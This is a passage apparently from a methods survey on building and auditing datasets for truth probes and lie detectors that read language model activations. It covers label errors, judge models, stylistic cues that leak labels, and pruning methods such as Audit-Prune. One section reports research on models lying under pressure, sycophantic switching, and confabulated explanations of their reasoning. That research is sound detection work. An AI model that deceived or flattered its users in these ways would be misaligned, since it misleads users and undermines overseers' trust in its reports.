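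These formulas describe averages over very many sentences. In a real dataset, the averages also contain sampling noise, which does not shrink along with w. As a rule of thumb, a dataset with error rate e is as useful as a correctly labeled one (1 − 2e)² times its size. At an error rate of 7.5%, 4,000 statements are as useful as about 2,900 correctly labeled ones.

Opinions do less damage than reversed labels. If a share s of each list is neither true nor false, and these statements are similar in both lists, they cancel in the subtraction and only shrink w by a factor of 1 − s. But if opinions such as the one about apples appear mainly in the true list, they don't cancel, and the probe may learn to respond to words like "good".

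The two lists may also have different error rates. Suppose a generator answers hard questions and is wrong 28% of the time, as Gemini 3 Pro was on SimpleQA Verified. A researcher turns the answers into "true" statements and makes false ones by replacing each answer with an arbitrary one. Then 28% of the statements in the true list will be mislabelled, but almost none in the false list. If the errors are otherwise random, w again keeps its direction and shrinks by a factor of 1 − 0.28 = 0.72. The cut-off moves because the data now contain more falsehoods than truths. It shifts towards the average false statement by 14% of the distance between the two averages, so the probe will call a few more falsehoods true, though its AUROC will not change.

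Logistic regression has no such guarantee. Its loss is largest for confident mistakes, so a true sentence labeled false strongly affects the weights if the probe gives it a high probability of being true. When a dataset has fewer sentences than each activation has numbers, logistic regression can usually find weights that fit every label, including the wrong ones. In FLEED, each kind of truth except ethical has about 1,200 statements, while each Llama-3.3-70B activation has 8,192 numbers. Researchers usually add a penalty on large weights, which makes it harder to fit the wrong labels.

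Random errors also affect the score that a probe gets on test data. Let a be the share of test statements that the probe classifies correctly according to the facts. The probe agrees with the label when both are right or both are wrong, so the measured accuracy is

a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e.

If a probe's true accuracy a is 98% and the share of wrong labels e is 7.5%, its measured accuracy is 0.98 × 0.925 + 0.02 × 0.075 = 0.908. The probe is wrong about one statement in 50 but appears to be wrong about one in 11. Someone who knows e can recover the true accuracy by subtracting e from the measured accuracy and dividing the result by 1 − 2e, which here gives (0.908 − 0.075) / 0.85 = 0.98.

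AUROC follows the same formula. If A is the AUROC with correct labels, the measured value is e + (1 − 2e)A, because a wrong label on one of the two statements being compared makes either result equally likely, and wrong labels on both reverse the result. Even a perfect probe can't score above 1 − e, so a probe's AUROC gives a rough upper limit on the error rate of a dataset that has no published one. Ying and colleagues do not say how many of FLEED's labels were wrong, but their probes had AUROCs above 0.95 on held-out statements of the same kind. If the remaining errors were random, they affected fewer than 5% of the labels.

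### Errors that have something in common

The reasoning so far assumes that a mislabeled falsehood is an ordinary falsehood. This is unlikely when the generator has a fact wrong, because many of its mistakes will be popular misconceptions. The generator puts these often-repeated falsehoods in the true list. The corresponding truths sound surprising, and if the generator writes them at all, it puts them in the false list.

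Let μ(true) and μ(false) now be the averages for correctly labeled statements. Let c be the difference between the average falsehood labeled true and the average correctly labeled falsehood, and let d be the same difference for truths labeled false. Then

w = (1 − 2e) [μ(true) − μ(false)] + e(c − d).

If the labelling errors are random, c and d are both zero on average. If they come from misconceptions, d points away from "commonly believed" and c points towards it, and together they turn w in that direction.

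For example, let the first number in an activation stand for truth and the second for how commonly people believe the statement. Correctly labeled truths average (1, 0) and correctly labeled falsehoods (−1, 0). Misconceptions labeled true are at (−1, 2), and surprising truths labeled false are at (1, −2). With e = 7.5%, the direction is

0.85 × (2, 0) + 0.075 × (0, 4) = (1.7, 0.3),

which is about 10 degrees away from truth. An ordinary falsehood scores −1.7 and a misconception −1.1, so the probe still gets both right, though it is less sure of the misconception. With e = 20%, the direction is (1.2, 0.8), and the misconception scores +0.4. The probe now calls it true.

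Measured accuracy won't reveal wrong labels if the test set comes from the same generator. With an error rate of 7.5%, a probe that tracked the facts perfectly would score 92.5%, while one that matched all the generator's verdicts, including the mistakes, would score 100%. Random errors make a probe look worse than it is, but shared misconceptions can make it look better. Shared misconceptions can also affect the choice of layer, since researchers often pick the one with the highest validation score and would then favor a layer that reflects the generator's mistakes.

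Errors can also cluster by topic. Suppose half of a dataset is biology with 30% of labels reversed, and half is geography with none reversed. Biology's contribution to w shrinks to 1 − 0.6 = 0.4 of its original size, while geography's is unchanged. If truth had the same direction in both topics, this would only shorten w. But Ying and colleagues found directions that work for one kind of truth and not for others. A probe trained on this dataset would lean towards geography's direction, and the researcher might conclude that truth in biology is harder to read.

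The average error rate is not enough to judge a dataset. A dataset with random errors in 8% of its labels may well train a better probe than one with errors in 4% of its labels, if nearly all of those errors are misconceptions.

### Reading a sample or reading everything

The cheapest check is to read some statements and count the wrong labels. If a reader finds 24 errors in a random sample of 300, the estimated rate p is 8%. The 95% margin is about

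1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n) = 1.96 × √(0.08 × 0.92/300) = 0.031,

so the true rate is probably between 5 and 11%. Finding no errors at all in 300 statements would suggest a rate below about 1%.

Checking a sample of the labels gives an estimate of the error rate but corrects few of the errors. If 8% of the labels in a dataset of 4,000 statements are wrong, there are 320 errors, and correcting the 24 found in a sample of 300 leaves 296. A sample can also miss small clusters of errors. If 40 of the 4,000 statements are about medicine and half of those are mislabeled, the sample will contain only about three medical statements. Sampling a fixed number of statements from each topic makes such clusters easier to find. Recording the type of each error also helps, because the type determines whether the errors are likely to change the direction the probe learns.

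Reading every statement lets researchers remove errors as well as count them. At 20 seconds per statement, Fulay and colleagues would have needed about 22 hours to read all 4,000 of theirs. Von Klinski and colleagues read every question in their smaller set about characters with false beliefs. About 9% of the questions that a judge model had accepted were later removed, though some may have been removed for reasons other than a wrong label, such as a model failing to play its part.

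The quality of the check depends on the reader, and in this case the first author did it alone. Two readers who work separately can compare results, and the statements they disagree on are often vague. But people who check from memory will accept any misconception they share, which may be why the people who checked Azaria and Mitchell's data accepted "Humans have five senses".

As a further check, Von Klinski and colleagues asked the subject model each question five times in its ordinary role as an assistant and dropped the question if the answers did not agree with the label. This catches wrong labels when the model answers correctly. It also removes correctly labelled questions that the model gets wrong, which suited them because they wanted only facts the model could state correctly. A question stays in if the label and the model's answers are wrong in the same way.

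### Judge models

A judge model is a language model that checks existing statements or labels. It can read a whole dataset in minutes, so researchers increasingly use one before or instead of a human reader. It helps less when it makes the same mistakes as the model that generated the dataset.

Take 1,000 statements, of which 50 have the wrong label. An independent judge that misses 5% of the errors leaves 2.5 wrong labels, or about 0.25%. A judge that misses 60% of them, because it believes most of the same falsehoods, leaves 30, or about 3%. Suppose that either judge also objects to 5% of the 950 correct labels. The researcher can drop every statement that the judge objects to or reverse its label:

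| Check | Wrong labels left | Correct statements lost |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 0 |
| Independent judge, drop | 2.5 | 47.5 |
| Independent judge, reverse | 50 | 0 |
| Judge with shared mistakes, drop | 30 | 47.5 |
| Judge with shared mistakes, reverse | 77.5 | 0 |

Reversing labels whenever a 95% accurate judge disagrees with them doesn't reduce the number of wrong labels here, because the judge introduces as many errors as it corrects. If the judge makes the same mistakes as the generator, reversing labels makes the dataset worse. Dropping the statements the judge flags is safer, but a cautious judge will tend to flag difficult ones, leaving a set that is easier than the original.

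A judge model trained differently from the generator will catch slips and odd one-off mistakes. The errors it misses will mostly be falsehoods that both models learned from the same kind of text. These are the errors most likely to change the direction the probe learns, so the errors a judge removes may be fairly harmless compared with those it leaves.

Fulay and colleagues used language models to judge their political statements, which GPT-3.5 Turbo had written. A close relative, GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, judged a random 300 pairs and gave the intended side as a likely answer for 295 of the left-leaning statements and 292 of the right-leaning ones. That could merely mean that GPT-3.5 is consistent with itself. The better evidence is that a small Google model, Gemma-2B-instruct, gave very similar results on all 13,855 pairs.

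The researchers then read the statements that the judges had found least typical of their side. Only a few were clearly wrong. More often, a statement expressed one side's view in the other side's style. One right-leaning statement, for example, was about parents' freedom to choose early education that fits their "values and preferences". The judges had evidently responded to style as well as content. A judge of truth could similarly accept a falsehood because it is worded like a textbook.

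Von Klinski and colleagues used one of their three subject models to judge the answers of all three, including its own. But they gave it a reference answer to each question, so it only had to compare two texts, which is much easier than deciding what is true. Human reviewers then had to catch any questions whose reference answers were wrong.

If three independent judges each miss 5% of the errors, a majority vote misses only about 0.7%. But if all three mistake the falsehoods behind 60% of the errors for truths, the majority still misses at least 60%. *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize* (Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues, 2026), a study from Anthropic and its fellowship program, compared five judges with a human annotator on conversations in which a model might have lied. The majority vote of all five did as well as GPT-5, the best single judge, in five categories of lie and slightly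 worse in the other two. Those two differences amount to one conversation each, out of at most ten per category, but there is no sign that voting helped.

### Looking statements up

A judge can also search for sources and compare the statement with them, so its mistakes depend less on what models learned in training. Searching works best for claims with one definite answer in a reliable record, such as a date, an atomic number or the location of a city. It would also help with the population of the earth, since a current page gives a current figure.

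Searching does not remove every error. Popular misconceptions are on the web too, and a search for the number of human senses will turn up many pages that say five. The judge also has to find the right page and read it correctly. According to Hacks/Hackers, Gemini 3 Pro scored 83.8% on the part of FACTS that allows web searches. Those questions are hard, and the score can't be compared directly with the 76.4% on the closed-book part, but it shows that a model with a search engine can still be wrong. No source will settle whether apples are a good source of fiber, so a researcher has to reword such a statement or drop it.

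The checks work better together. If 200 of 4,000 statements have wrong labels, an independent judge like the one in the table objects to 190 of the wrong labels and 190 of the correct ones. A person looks up those 380 statements, corrects the wrong labels, and then looks up a random 300 of the 3,620 statements that the judge accepted. About ten of the accepted statements still have wrong labels, so the sample will probably contain one or none of them.

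If the judge makes the same mistakes as the generator, it flags only 80 of the wrong labels. The other 120 are among the 3,730 accepted statements, and a sample of 300 should contain about ten of them. This second sample exposes a poor judge if the person looks the facts up instead of relying on memory. In either case, the person checks fewer than 700 statements. If that is too many, it makes sense to check the test set first, because errors there distort every comparison between probes.

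Rereading the statements where the probe confidently disagrees with the label also finds errors. But correcting labels only where the probe disagrees will raise its measured accuracy, even if the labels it agrees with contain just as many mistakes.

### Why lies are harder to label than facts

The label "true" depends only on the statement and the world, but the label "lie" also depends on what the model believes, which nobody can look up. Hopkins and colleagues define a lie as a false statement that the model knows to be false. They collected about 200,000 examples from eight families of models in 12 settings designed to elicit lies. For factual questions, they first asked a model neutrally and recorded the answer as its belief. They then asked again under pressure, for instance by telling the model that it managed a family's public image. If the new answer contradicted the recorded belief,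 they treated it as a candidate lie.

GPT-5 then judged the candidates with all the available information about the correct answers, and about 25% of the labels changed. The changes were concentrated in settings that involve sycophancy. In one variant, which tests whether a model judges a message differently when it appears to be the model's own, 46% of the labels changed. The 25% figure measures how often two ways of labeling disagreed, so it is not an error rate in the same sense as the TruthGen figure. Hopkins and colleagues write that they find it hard to trust even their best labels. GPT-5 agreed with the human annotator on about four-fifths of 65 conversations.

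Chance explains part of this. A model that is unsure of an answer may change it when asked again, whatever the user thinks. Some of these changes will happen to match the user's opinion, and a rule based only on changed answers will count them as lies. Ying and colleagues built a similar dataset from science and mathematics questions, in which Llama-3.3-70B switched to the user's answer 8.5% of the time. The switches were more common when the model had been less confident in its original answer. Both real deference and random variation could produce this pattern, and if even a few percent of answers switched at random, they would make up a large share of the 8.5%. Ying and colleagues also kept only confident original answers, or only correct ones, and got much the same probe results either way.

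A model role-playing as a drug company's spokesperson may blame a recall on packaging when its instructions mention contamination. Hopkins and colleagues point out that the model may hold different beliefs while it plays the part. If so, its neutral answer would be weak evidence of what it believed at the time, their labels for such cases would be wrong, and a detector trained on them would learn to recognize a change of role.

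A model may also give a false account of its own reasoning without knowing it is false. In one setting, Hopkins and colleagues showed models examples in which a star marked the correct answer, then put the star next to a wrong one. Some models picked the starred answer and justified it with an argument about the subject. Labeling this explanation a lie assumes the model could tell that the star had influenced its answer. If the part of the process that writes the explanation has no access to that information, the model has made up a plausible reason without concealing anything.

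The definition leaves room for disagreement. The judges' instructions say to go by content and not to infer intent, but also that honest mistakes are not lies and that an omission must be deliberate. A judge can't apply the last two rules without some view of what the model knew or intended.

These remaining errors are probably not random. Hopkins and colleagues trained Gemma-3 models to say whether they had lied, and these detectors reached an AUROC of 0.95 on the kinds of lies in the training data. If about a fifth of the labels were wrong at random, as the comparison with the human annotator might suggest, no detector could have scored much above 0.8. Either the labels are better than that small comparison suggests, or the detectors learned to predict the labeling mistakes along with the lies. On kinds of lies absent from training, the AUROC was only 0.70 to 0.75, and Hopkins and colleagues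 suspect that a detector trained on sycophancy learns to spot agreement with the user.

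## Wording that gives the label away

A dataset with no wrong labels can still train a bad truth probe. If a language model words its true statements differently from its false ones, the probe can separate them by wording and learn little about truth.

Proebsting and Poliak (2025), in *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, found this problem in a related kind of data. They had three language models rebuild part of the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI). For the original, crowd workers read a photo caption and wrote three sentences: one definitely true of the photo, one that might be true and one definitely false. If the wording gave nothing away, a guess made without the caption would be right about a third of the time. The researchers trained BERT, an older and much smaller language model, to guess from the sentence alone. It was right for 72% of the crowd workers'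 sentences and for 86 to 96% of those written by GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral 7B.

Wrong labels don't explain the gap. When the researchers checked 300 items from each source by hand, they agreed with 94.3% of GPT-4's labels and 92.7% of the crowd workers'.

### What counts as a fingerprint

A stylistic fingerprint is a feature of wording that is more common in a generator's true statements than in its false ones, or the reverse. The feature can be a word, a phrase, a sentence structure or a length. Let p be the share of true statements that have the feature and q the share of false statements that have it. If the two lists are equally long, someone who guesses labels from this feature alone will be right with a frequency of

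1/2 + |p − q| / 2.

If a word appears in 30% of the statements in both lists, guessing a statement's label from whether it contains that word is right 50% of the time, which is no better than chance. If the word appears in 30% of one list and 10% of the other, the guess is right 60% of the time.

Wording can give a label away even when the label is correct. FLEED, the dataset that Ying and colleagues made with Gemini, contains the statement "Peter Pan cannot fly", correctly labeled false. The word "cannot" still helps give the label away if it is rarer among the true statements.

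An imbalance in topics can be mistaken for a difference in how true and false statements are worded. If more of the true statements are about biology, a classifier that counts words will use "cell" as well as "not" to predict the label. A researcher can check for this by comparing word counts in true and false statements on the same topic. If "not" is still more common in the false statements about biology than in the true ones, topic can't be the reason.

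Wording that gives the label away can be hard to separate from falsehood itself, because the words of a statement also determine whether it is true. One test is whether the writer could have produced a statement with the same label without that wording. A false claim about human chromosomes doesn't need the word "not", since "Humans have 24 pairs of chromosomes" is also false. But a false statement of the form "x is larger than y" can't put the larger number first. When Garg's classifier got 99% of such statements right from their wording, it had probably learned a crude version of the comparison that determines whether they are true, rather than a feature of style.

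### How generators produce them

Negation is the most obvious wording that gives the label away. A language model that turns facts into falsehoods will often add "not", so the word suggests that a statement is false. In Mistral's version of SNLI, 94% of the sentences with "not" were contradictions. But the pattern reverses for popular myths, because the true statement is often a denial of the myth.

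Hedged statements tend to be true, because a careful writer qualifies a true claim until it is accurate but doesn't need to qualify a false one. One of the true facts that ChatGPT wrote for Azaria and Mitchell says that the moon's gravity "primarily" causes the tides, because the sun also contributes. Statements with absolute words tend to be false, since a claim about everyone is easy to make false. In Llama 2's version of SNLI, sentences with "Everyone" were contradictions 93% of the time.

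True statements can also be vaguer than false ones. Given a caption about two women hiking in the wilderness, GPT-4 wrote "People are outdoors" as the true sentence and "Two women are swimming in a pool" as the false one. A vague sentence is unlikely to be wrong, and swimming in a pool clearly rules out hiking. GPT-4 used "swimming in a pool" more than 10,000 times in a training set of about 134,000 sentences.

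Numbers may be rounder in false statements than in true ones, because the facts determine the number in a true statement but the generator chooses the number in a false one. FLEED's true statement about Marty McFly, the hero of *Back to the Future*, says that he traveled to 1955, and the false version says that he traveled to the year 3000. One example doesn't establish a pattern, but if a generator regularly did this, round numbers would help identify the false statements.

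True and false items often differ in length when they come from different writers. In HaluEval QA, a benchmark of correct and made-up answers, the correct answers average 2.3 words and the made-up ones 11.2 (Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues, 2026, *Judging by the Cover*).

Substituting values from a table avoids most of these problems but can produce odd combinations of words. One false statement in Azaria and Mitchell's dataset is that the whale has a long snout, large ears and an ability to dig up termites. These words may all occur in a true statement about another animal, so no single word gives the label away. Their combination with "whale" still does, because a language model can recognize that it is unusual without checking it against facts about whales.

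Language models copy wording from their prompts. Llama 2 used "Someone" and "catch" almost only in sentences that might be true, and Proebsting and Poliak's prompt included an example of such a sentence that contained both words. Researchers can therefore accidentally introduce words that give the label away when they choose examples.

### One word, worked through

Ying and colleagues suggested four methods to Gemini for making claims false, one of which was adding "not" or "no". They don't report how often Gemini used each method. If it used all four equally often, and used these words only to make claims false, they would appear in a quarter of the false statements and none of the true ones.

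With 600 true and 600 false statements, the rule "not means false" correctly labels all 600 true statements and 150 of the false ones. That is 750 out of 1,200, or 62.5%, without any knowledge of the subjects.

Both assumptions are rough. The real share of false statements with "not" or "no" could be higher than a quarter, because two of the three sample falsehoods in the prompt contain one of these words and generators copy examples. But a few true statements do contain "not", such as one that gives the contrapositive of "If P then Q" as "If not Q, then not P".

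A small example shows what the word can do to a probe. Let an activation have two numbers. The first is 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and the second is 4 if the statement contains "not" and 0 otherwise. The average true statement is then (1, 0) and the average false statement is (−1, 1), because a quarter of the false ones have a 4 in second place. The difference-of-means probe is w = (2, −1), and the overall mean is (0, 0.5). The scores are:

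| Statement | In the training data? | Activation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| True, plain | Yes | (1, 0) | 2.5 |
| False, plain | Yes | (−1, 0) | −1.5 |
| False, with "not" | Yes | (−1, 4) | −5.5 |
| True, with "not" | No | (1, 4) | −1.5 |

The probe classifies every statement in the dataset correctly, and would do just as well on new ones from the same generator, but it classifies every true statement containing "not" as false. Whether it makes this error depends on how strongly the activations represent "not". If the second number were 1 instead of 4, a true statement containing "not" would score about 1.8 and the probe would classify it correctly.

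As evidence that their data are well controlled, Ying and colleagues plotted the activations along the directions of greatest variation and found true and false statements mixed together. This rules out a large difference between the two lists, but not a subtle difference in wording. A linear probe can find a direction for truth that doesn't show up in the plot, and a direction for "not" could be missing from it in the same way.

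### Measuring the leak

The usual way to measure leakage is to train a text-only baseline, a classifier given the words of each statement but not the subject model's activations. The baseline should be trained and tested on the same statements as the probe so that their scores are comparable.

*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) describes a simple check, which the researchers used on probes for unsafe prompts. They turned each prompt into a list of numbers, one per word in the vocabulary. Each number is based on how often the word occurs in the prompt, with less weight for words that occur in most prompts (TF-IDF). They then fitted a logistic regression to the lists, the same method they used for the probe. They tried four inputs: single words, single words plus pairs of neighboring words, sequences of three to five characters, and the number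 of characters alone. The character sequences worked best, so they compared the probe with that version.

It is sensible to report the best of several baselines, because a weak one can miss wording that gives the label away. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) compares several word-based classifiers and keeps the strongest, which still did much worse than the paper's probe on the evaluation datasets. That classifier was trained on synthetic text, so the comparison would miss any cue in that text that doesn't carry over to the evaluation data.

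A baseline can also use a few chosen features, such as length and the number of negations. The result is easy to interpret, but the baseline misses any cue that nobody thought to include. Sentence embeddings from a pretrained model capture almost anything about the wording, but they may capture truth as well. Namjoo and colleagues cite an experiment in which a fine-tuned language model with four billion parameters picked the correct answer to 83% of the questions in TruthfulQA without seeing the questions. Some of that success may come from wording and some from knowing which answers are true, and the score doesn't show how much comes from each. Word counts are safer because they contain no outside knowledge.

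Researchers usually divide the data into several parts, called folds, and test a classifier on each fold after training it on the others. The two members of a pair need to stay in the same fold, as in tests of the probe itself, but here the reason is that splitting them can hide a leak. If "Humans have 23 pairs of chromosomes" is in the training data and its false partner is in the test data, the classifier learns to associate "chromosomes" with truth and then calls the partner true, which lowers the classifier's score. Garg saw an extreme form of this effect with a classifier trained on Marks and Tegmark's statements about cities. The test statements used the same cities and countries but added "not", so every label was reversed. The classifier had memorized some of the city-country pairs and got only 35% right.

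Small test sets make the scores noisy. Garg's baseline scored 65% on Marks and Tegmark's Spanish–English translations, but the 95% interval was 52 to 76%, so the leak could be large or almost nothing. On their set of common claims it scored 62%, with an interval of 59 to 65%, which is clear evidence of a modest leak. On most of their other sets it scored close to 50%.

To put a probe's score in context, Garg subtracts the baseline's accuracy from it and divides by the room that was left:

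(probe − baseline) / (1 − baseline).

A probe with 95% accuracy on data with a 62.5% baseline has closed 0.325 / 0.375, or 87%, of the gap between the baseline and a perfect score. This percentage is approximate, since a better text-only classifier might raise the baseline. A high percentage also doesn't show that the probe ignores the cue. The probe in the table above would score 100% and close the whole gap, although it relies partly on "not".

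### Six features and TruthfulQA

In September 2026, Namjoo and colleagues published an audit of the current version of TruthfulQA, a benchmark of 790 questions about popular misconceptions, each with one correct and one incorrect answer. People wrote the questions and answers, but the audit's method works just as well on statements written by a language model.

A logistic regression classified answers as correct or incorrect with 68.9% accuracy and an AUROC of 0.715, using six features of each answer and no information from the question. The features were the number of negation words, whether the answer opens with one, the rate of hedges such as "probably", the number of words, their average length and the share of distinct words. Both answers to a question were kept in the same fold.

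Wording predicts the label mostly through negation. Without the two negation features, the AUROC fell to 0.592. "Nothing" appears in 61 correct answers and 0 incorrect ones, and "no" appears in 195 correct answers and 49 incorrect ones. Removing hedges lowered the AUROC by only 0.007.

Negation is associated with truth in this dataset, but probably with falsehood in FLEED. A probe that learned the cue from one dataset would be misled by it on the other. Namjoo and colleagues acknowledge that a negative answer is often the natural reply to a question about a myth. The cue therefore comes more from the subject matter than from careless writing, but a probe can use it just as easily.

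The same six features leak the label much more in some benchmarks with model-written falsehoods. On HaluEval QA they gave an AUROC of 0.973, almost all of it from length and similar features. On MedHallu, which pairs the conclusion of a medical study with a false answer written by a language model, they gave 0.821. Length alone gave 0.710 there, so making the answers equally long would not have fully removed the leak. On PIQA, a test of practical common sense, the six features gave 0.509, which is close to chance.

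Namjoo and colleagues also propose a way to clean a dataset, which they call Audit-Prune:

1. Train the classifier on the six features and note how much weight it gives each one.
2. Score each pair of answers by how strongly it supports the overall pattern. For example, a pair scores highly if the correct answer has several negations and the incorrect one has none.
3. Remove the pair with the highest score, retrain and repeat until the AUROC is no higher than a chosen limit.
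4. Go back through the removed pairs and restore any that don't push the AUROC over the limit.

A limit of 0.53 left 476 of the 790 pairs. The classifier's accuracy on these was 52.2% and its AUROC was 0.528. As a test for chance, the labels were randomly swapped within pairs 10,000 times. About 5% of the swaps gave an AUROC at least as high, so the wording may still give the label away slightly.

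They then tested whether the cleaning helps classifiers that work much like truth probes. They ran answers through nine frozen models and trained a logistic regression on the resulting activations. They tested the classifiers on 131 new pairs, written by Claude Opus 4.5, in which the usual cues are reversed, so the true answers are plain and the false ones are full of negations and hedges. With Llama-3.2-3B, a classifier trained on all of TruthfulQA chose the true answer 26.7% of the time. Training on the cleaned set raised this to 45.0%, while training on random subsets of the same size gave 24.2% on average. Eight of the nine models improved, and five of those improvements were statistically significant.

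Llama's 45.0% is still below chance. The classifier may have picked up cues that the six features don't cover. The false answers also state popular beliefs, which could make them seem true for reasons unrelated to style.

### Two early tests of generated statements

There are few direct measurements of leakage in generated truth datasets. Two older studies included text-only classifiers, but both leave important gaps.

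Fulay and colleagues investigated why reward models trained to favor true statements also favored left-leaning political ones. They considered whether writing style could be the cause. If negations were more common in both false and right-leaning statements, for instance, a model that learned to score negations lower would appear biased against right-leaning views. To test this, they trained a naive Bayes classifier on each of their truth datasets. This classifier uses only word counts, with no knowledge of politics or facts. It counts how often each word and each two- or three-word sequence appears in true and in false statements, then combines the counts as if they were independent evidence.

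They then used these classifiers to score the political statements. The classifier trained on TruthGen, which GPT-4 and Gemini wrote, leaned the same way as the neural reward models trained on it. The classifiers for the other three datasets, which were not generated for the study, showed no clear relation to the neural models. Fulay and colleagues conclude that stylistic artifacts may be the most likely explanation for the lean with TruthGen, but not for most of the bias overall.

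This is indirect evidence that wording reveals the label, because the experiment measured political lean and not how well wording predicts truth. Fulay and colleagues don't report the classifier's accuracy on held-out TruthGen statements, which would show how much the wording reveals. The classifier also can't separate style from topic. If TruthGen's true statements mention forests and oceans more often than its false ones, the classifier will give higher truth scores to political statements about the environment, and left-leaning ones may use those words more. Two models can also lean the same way for different reasons. The result is a good reason to test directly how well wording predicts truth in TruthGen, which would take minutes.

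Azaria and Mitchell trained a classifier with the same design as their probe on BERT's embeddings of their sentences, and tested both only on topics left out of training. On the 612 facts that ChatGPT wrote, the BERT classifier got 53.0% right, which is hardly distinguishable from guessing because the margin of error is about four percentage points. The probe got 68.2% on the same facts when it used the 20th layer of the subject model. The BERT classifier's average over the six topics was 54.3%.

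This makes it unlikely that the probe's result on the ChatGPT facts came from some simple cue that also separates true from false in the other topics. But those topics all came from tables, so they could not contain a habit peculiar to ChatGPT. If ChatGPT tended to write "primarily" in true statements and "always" in false ones, the baseline could not have learned it, and neither could the probe that was tested on those facts. This limitation matters more for later studies that trained truth probes on the ChatGPT facts themselves, since the 53% doesn't measure what such a probe could learn from their wording. Training and testing a baseline within the 612 facts would measure this, with each fact and its opposite kept on the same side of the split.

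Azaria and Mitchell also tested the BERT classifier on 245 sentences written by their subject model. Its accuracy was 51.2%, but its AUROC was 0.599, which means it ranked the sentences somewhat better than chance and the cut-off was in the wrong place. Reporting only a baseline's accuracy can hide a weak leak of the label through wording.

### Writing statements that leak less

A generator told to ignore style can still give the label away through its wording. For comparison with their misleading pairs, Namjoo and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.5 write 131 ordinary pairs and told it not to think about negation, hedging or length. A classifier that used only the six features picked the true answer 59.5% of the time when trained on TruthfulQA and 67.9% when trained on the cleaned version, presumably because the habits that remained in the cleaned data were closer to Claude's. The margin of error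 is about eight points, but both results are far enough above the 50% expected by chance to show clearly that wording revealed something about which answer was true.

Minimal pairs work better because the two statements differ only in the word or number that changes the truth value, as in "23 pairs" and "24 pairs" of chromosomes, so their length and hedging match. The changed words can still give the label away unless each value appears equally often in true and false statements, as it does when values are swapped between table rows. "Berlin", for example, should appear in a true statement about Germany and a false one about France. This kind of swap requires facts with interchangeable values and works best when the values are similar. Swapping details between two land animals that eat insects would give a more natural sentence than giving an anteater's diet to a whale.

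Fulay and colleagues requested statements of equal length, which is easy to check but doesn't control the choice of words. Comparing only the average lengths is also a mistake. If all the true statements have nine words, while half the false ones have five and half have thirteen, the averages match but every label can still be predicted from length alone.

The remedy for negation is to write negated truths as well as negated falsehoods. With one fact about a capital, this gives four statements:

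| | Plain | Negated |
|---|---|---|
| True | Paris is the capital of France. | Berlin is not the capital of France. |
| False | Berlin is the capital of France. | Paris is not the capital of France. |

"Not" appears once in each row, so it no longer predicts the label. The same is true of the odd combination of Berlin and France. To classify all four statements correctly, a probe has to combine the two cues, which is much closer to detecting whether a statement is true. Von Klinski and colleagues gave plain and negated statements equal weight when training their own probe.

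Inserting "not" doesn't always reverse a statement's truth value, since "Some birds can fly" and "Some birds cannot fly" are both true. Namjoo and colleagues had a similar problem with their misleading pairs. They wanted false answers that contained negations, but in the first batch Claude sometimes negated the myth itself and produced a true sentence. For example, an answer meant to be false might say that ostriches don't bury their heads in the sand. They had to add examples of this mistake to a rewritten prompt, have a second model check the results, and then check every pair against written sources. Rewriting statements to remove wording that gives the label away can therefore introduce label errors, so the labels need checking again afterwards.

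Answers need a mechanical check even when the instructions are precise. Namjoo and colleagues gave Claude exact limits on the number of words, negations and hedges in each answer, and told it to count them before replying. A simple program that applied these limits still rejected 61 of the 240 pairs.

Proebsting and Poliak's results suggest that using several generators will only partly dilute the habits of any one of them. Classifiers trained on one model's sentences did much better on the other models' sentences than on the crowd workers', so the models share many habits.

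If a baseline still finds a leak, the researcher can remove just enough items to make the feature equally common in both lists. In the FLEED example, dropping the 150 pairs whose false member contains "not" would remove the cue and leave 450 pairs. Replacing 150 of the plain true statements with negated true ones would also remove the cue, and would keep the dataset at its original size. It would be wrong to remove every item that the baseline gets right, since even a useless baseline gets half of them right. The rule "not means false" is correct for all the plain true statements and all the negated false ones in FLEED, so only plain false statements would be left.

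Pruning removes more questions on some subjects than on others. Audit-Prune removed 40% of TruthfulQA overall, including nine of ten questions about politics and thirteen of sixteen about nutrition, but none of the nine in the category "subjective". A probe trained on the remaining questions will have seen a different mix of topics. Pruning also removes only the cues that the baseline measures. Namjoo and colleagues compared their method with AFLite, an older method that uses sentence embeddings to find and remove the most predictable items. When both had cut the dataset to 476 pairs, the six features still gave an AUROC of 0.603 on AFLite's selection. Pruning a truth dataset with embeddings also risks discarding good training examples, because some of the pairs they make predictable may be those in which the truth is easiest to detect.

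Wording that gives the label away takes less work to find while the statements are still being written. A researcher can generate a few hundred, train a word-count baseline on them and look at the words with the largest weights. If "primarily" or "always" is near the top, changing the prompt may fix the problem in the next batch.

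## Testing whether a probe learned truth or wording

A text-only baseline shows how well the wording of a dataset's statements predicts their labels, but not whether a probe trained on that dataset relies on wording, truth or both. The probe's score on new statements from the same generator can't show this either, because wording and truth both predict the labels of those statements.

To find out, a researcher needs statements in which the cue and the truth come apart. Suppose that a probe's score is

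a·t + b·c + noise,

where t is 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, c is the same for the cue, and a and b are the weights that the probe gives them. In data like the training data, c equals t, so the average true statement scores 2(a + b) above the average false one. If the cue is absent (c = 0), the gap is 2a. If the cue is reversed, it is 2(a − b). With a = 1, b = 2 and noise with a standard deviation of 1, the AUROC is about 1.00 on familiar data, 0.92 without the cue and 0.08 with the cue reversed. A score near 0 on reversed data therefore means that the cue outweighs truth. The probe may still be reading truth as well.

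### Data built another way

The ethical items in FLEED come from the older ETHICS dataset, not from Gemini, and end in one of two fixed replies, "This is wrong" or "This is not wrong". Ying and colleagues trained logistic regressions on activations from layer 33 of Llama-3.3-70B, averaged over the tokens of each reply. The probes scored above 0.95 on the kind of truth they were trained on and also performed well on the other four kinds. For example, the probe trained on definitional truth had an AUROC of 0.99 on empirical truth.

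The transfer between Gemini's claims and the ethical items is the best evidence in FLEED that the probes learned more than the wording that distinguishes true statements from false ones. Each ethical item has two possible replies, and either can be true. A probe that had only learned to treat "not" as a sign of falsehood would classify every "This is not wrong" as false, so it would do no better than chance if each reply is true about half the time. Cues such as rounder numbers or vaguer claims wouldn't help a probe on these items either.

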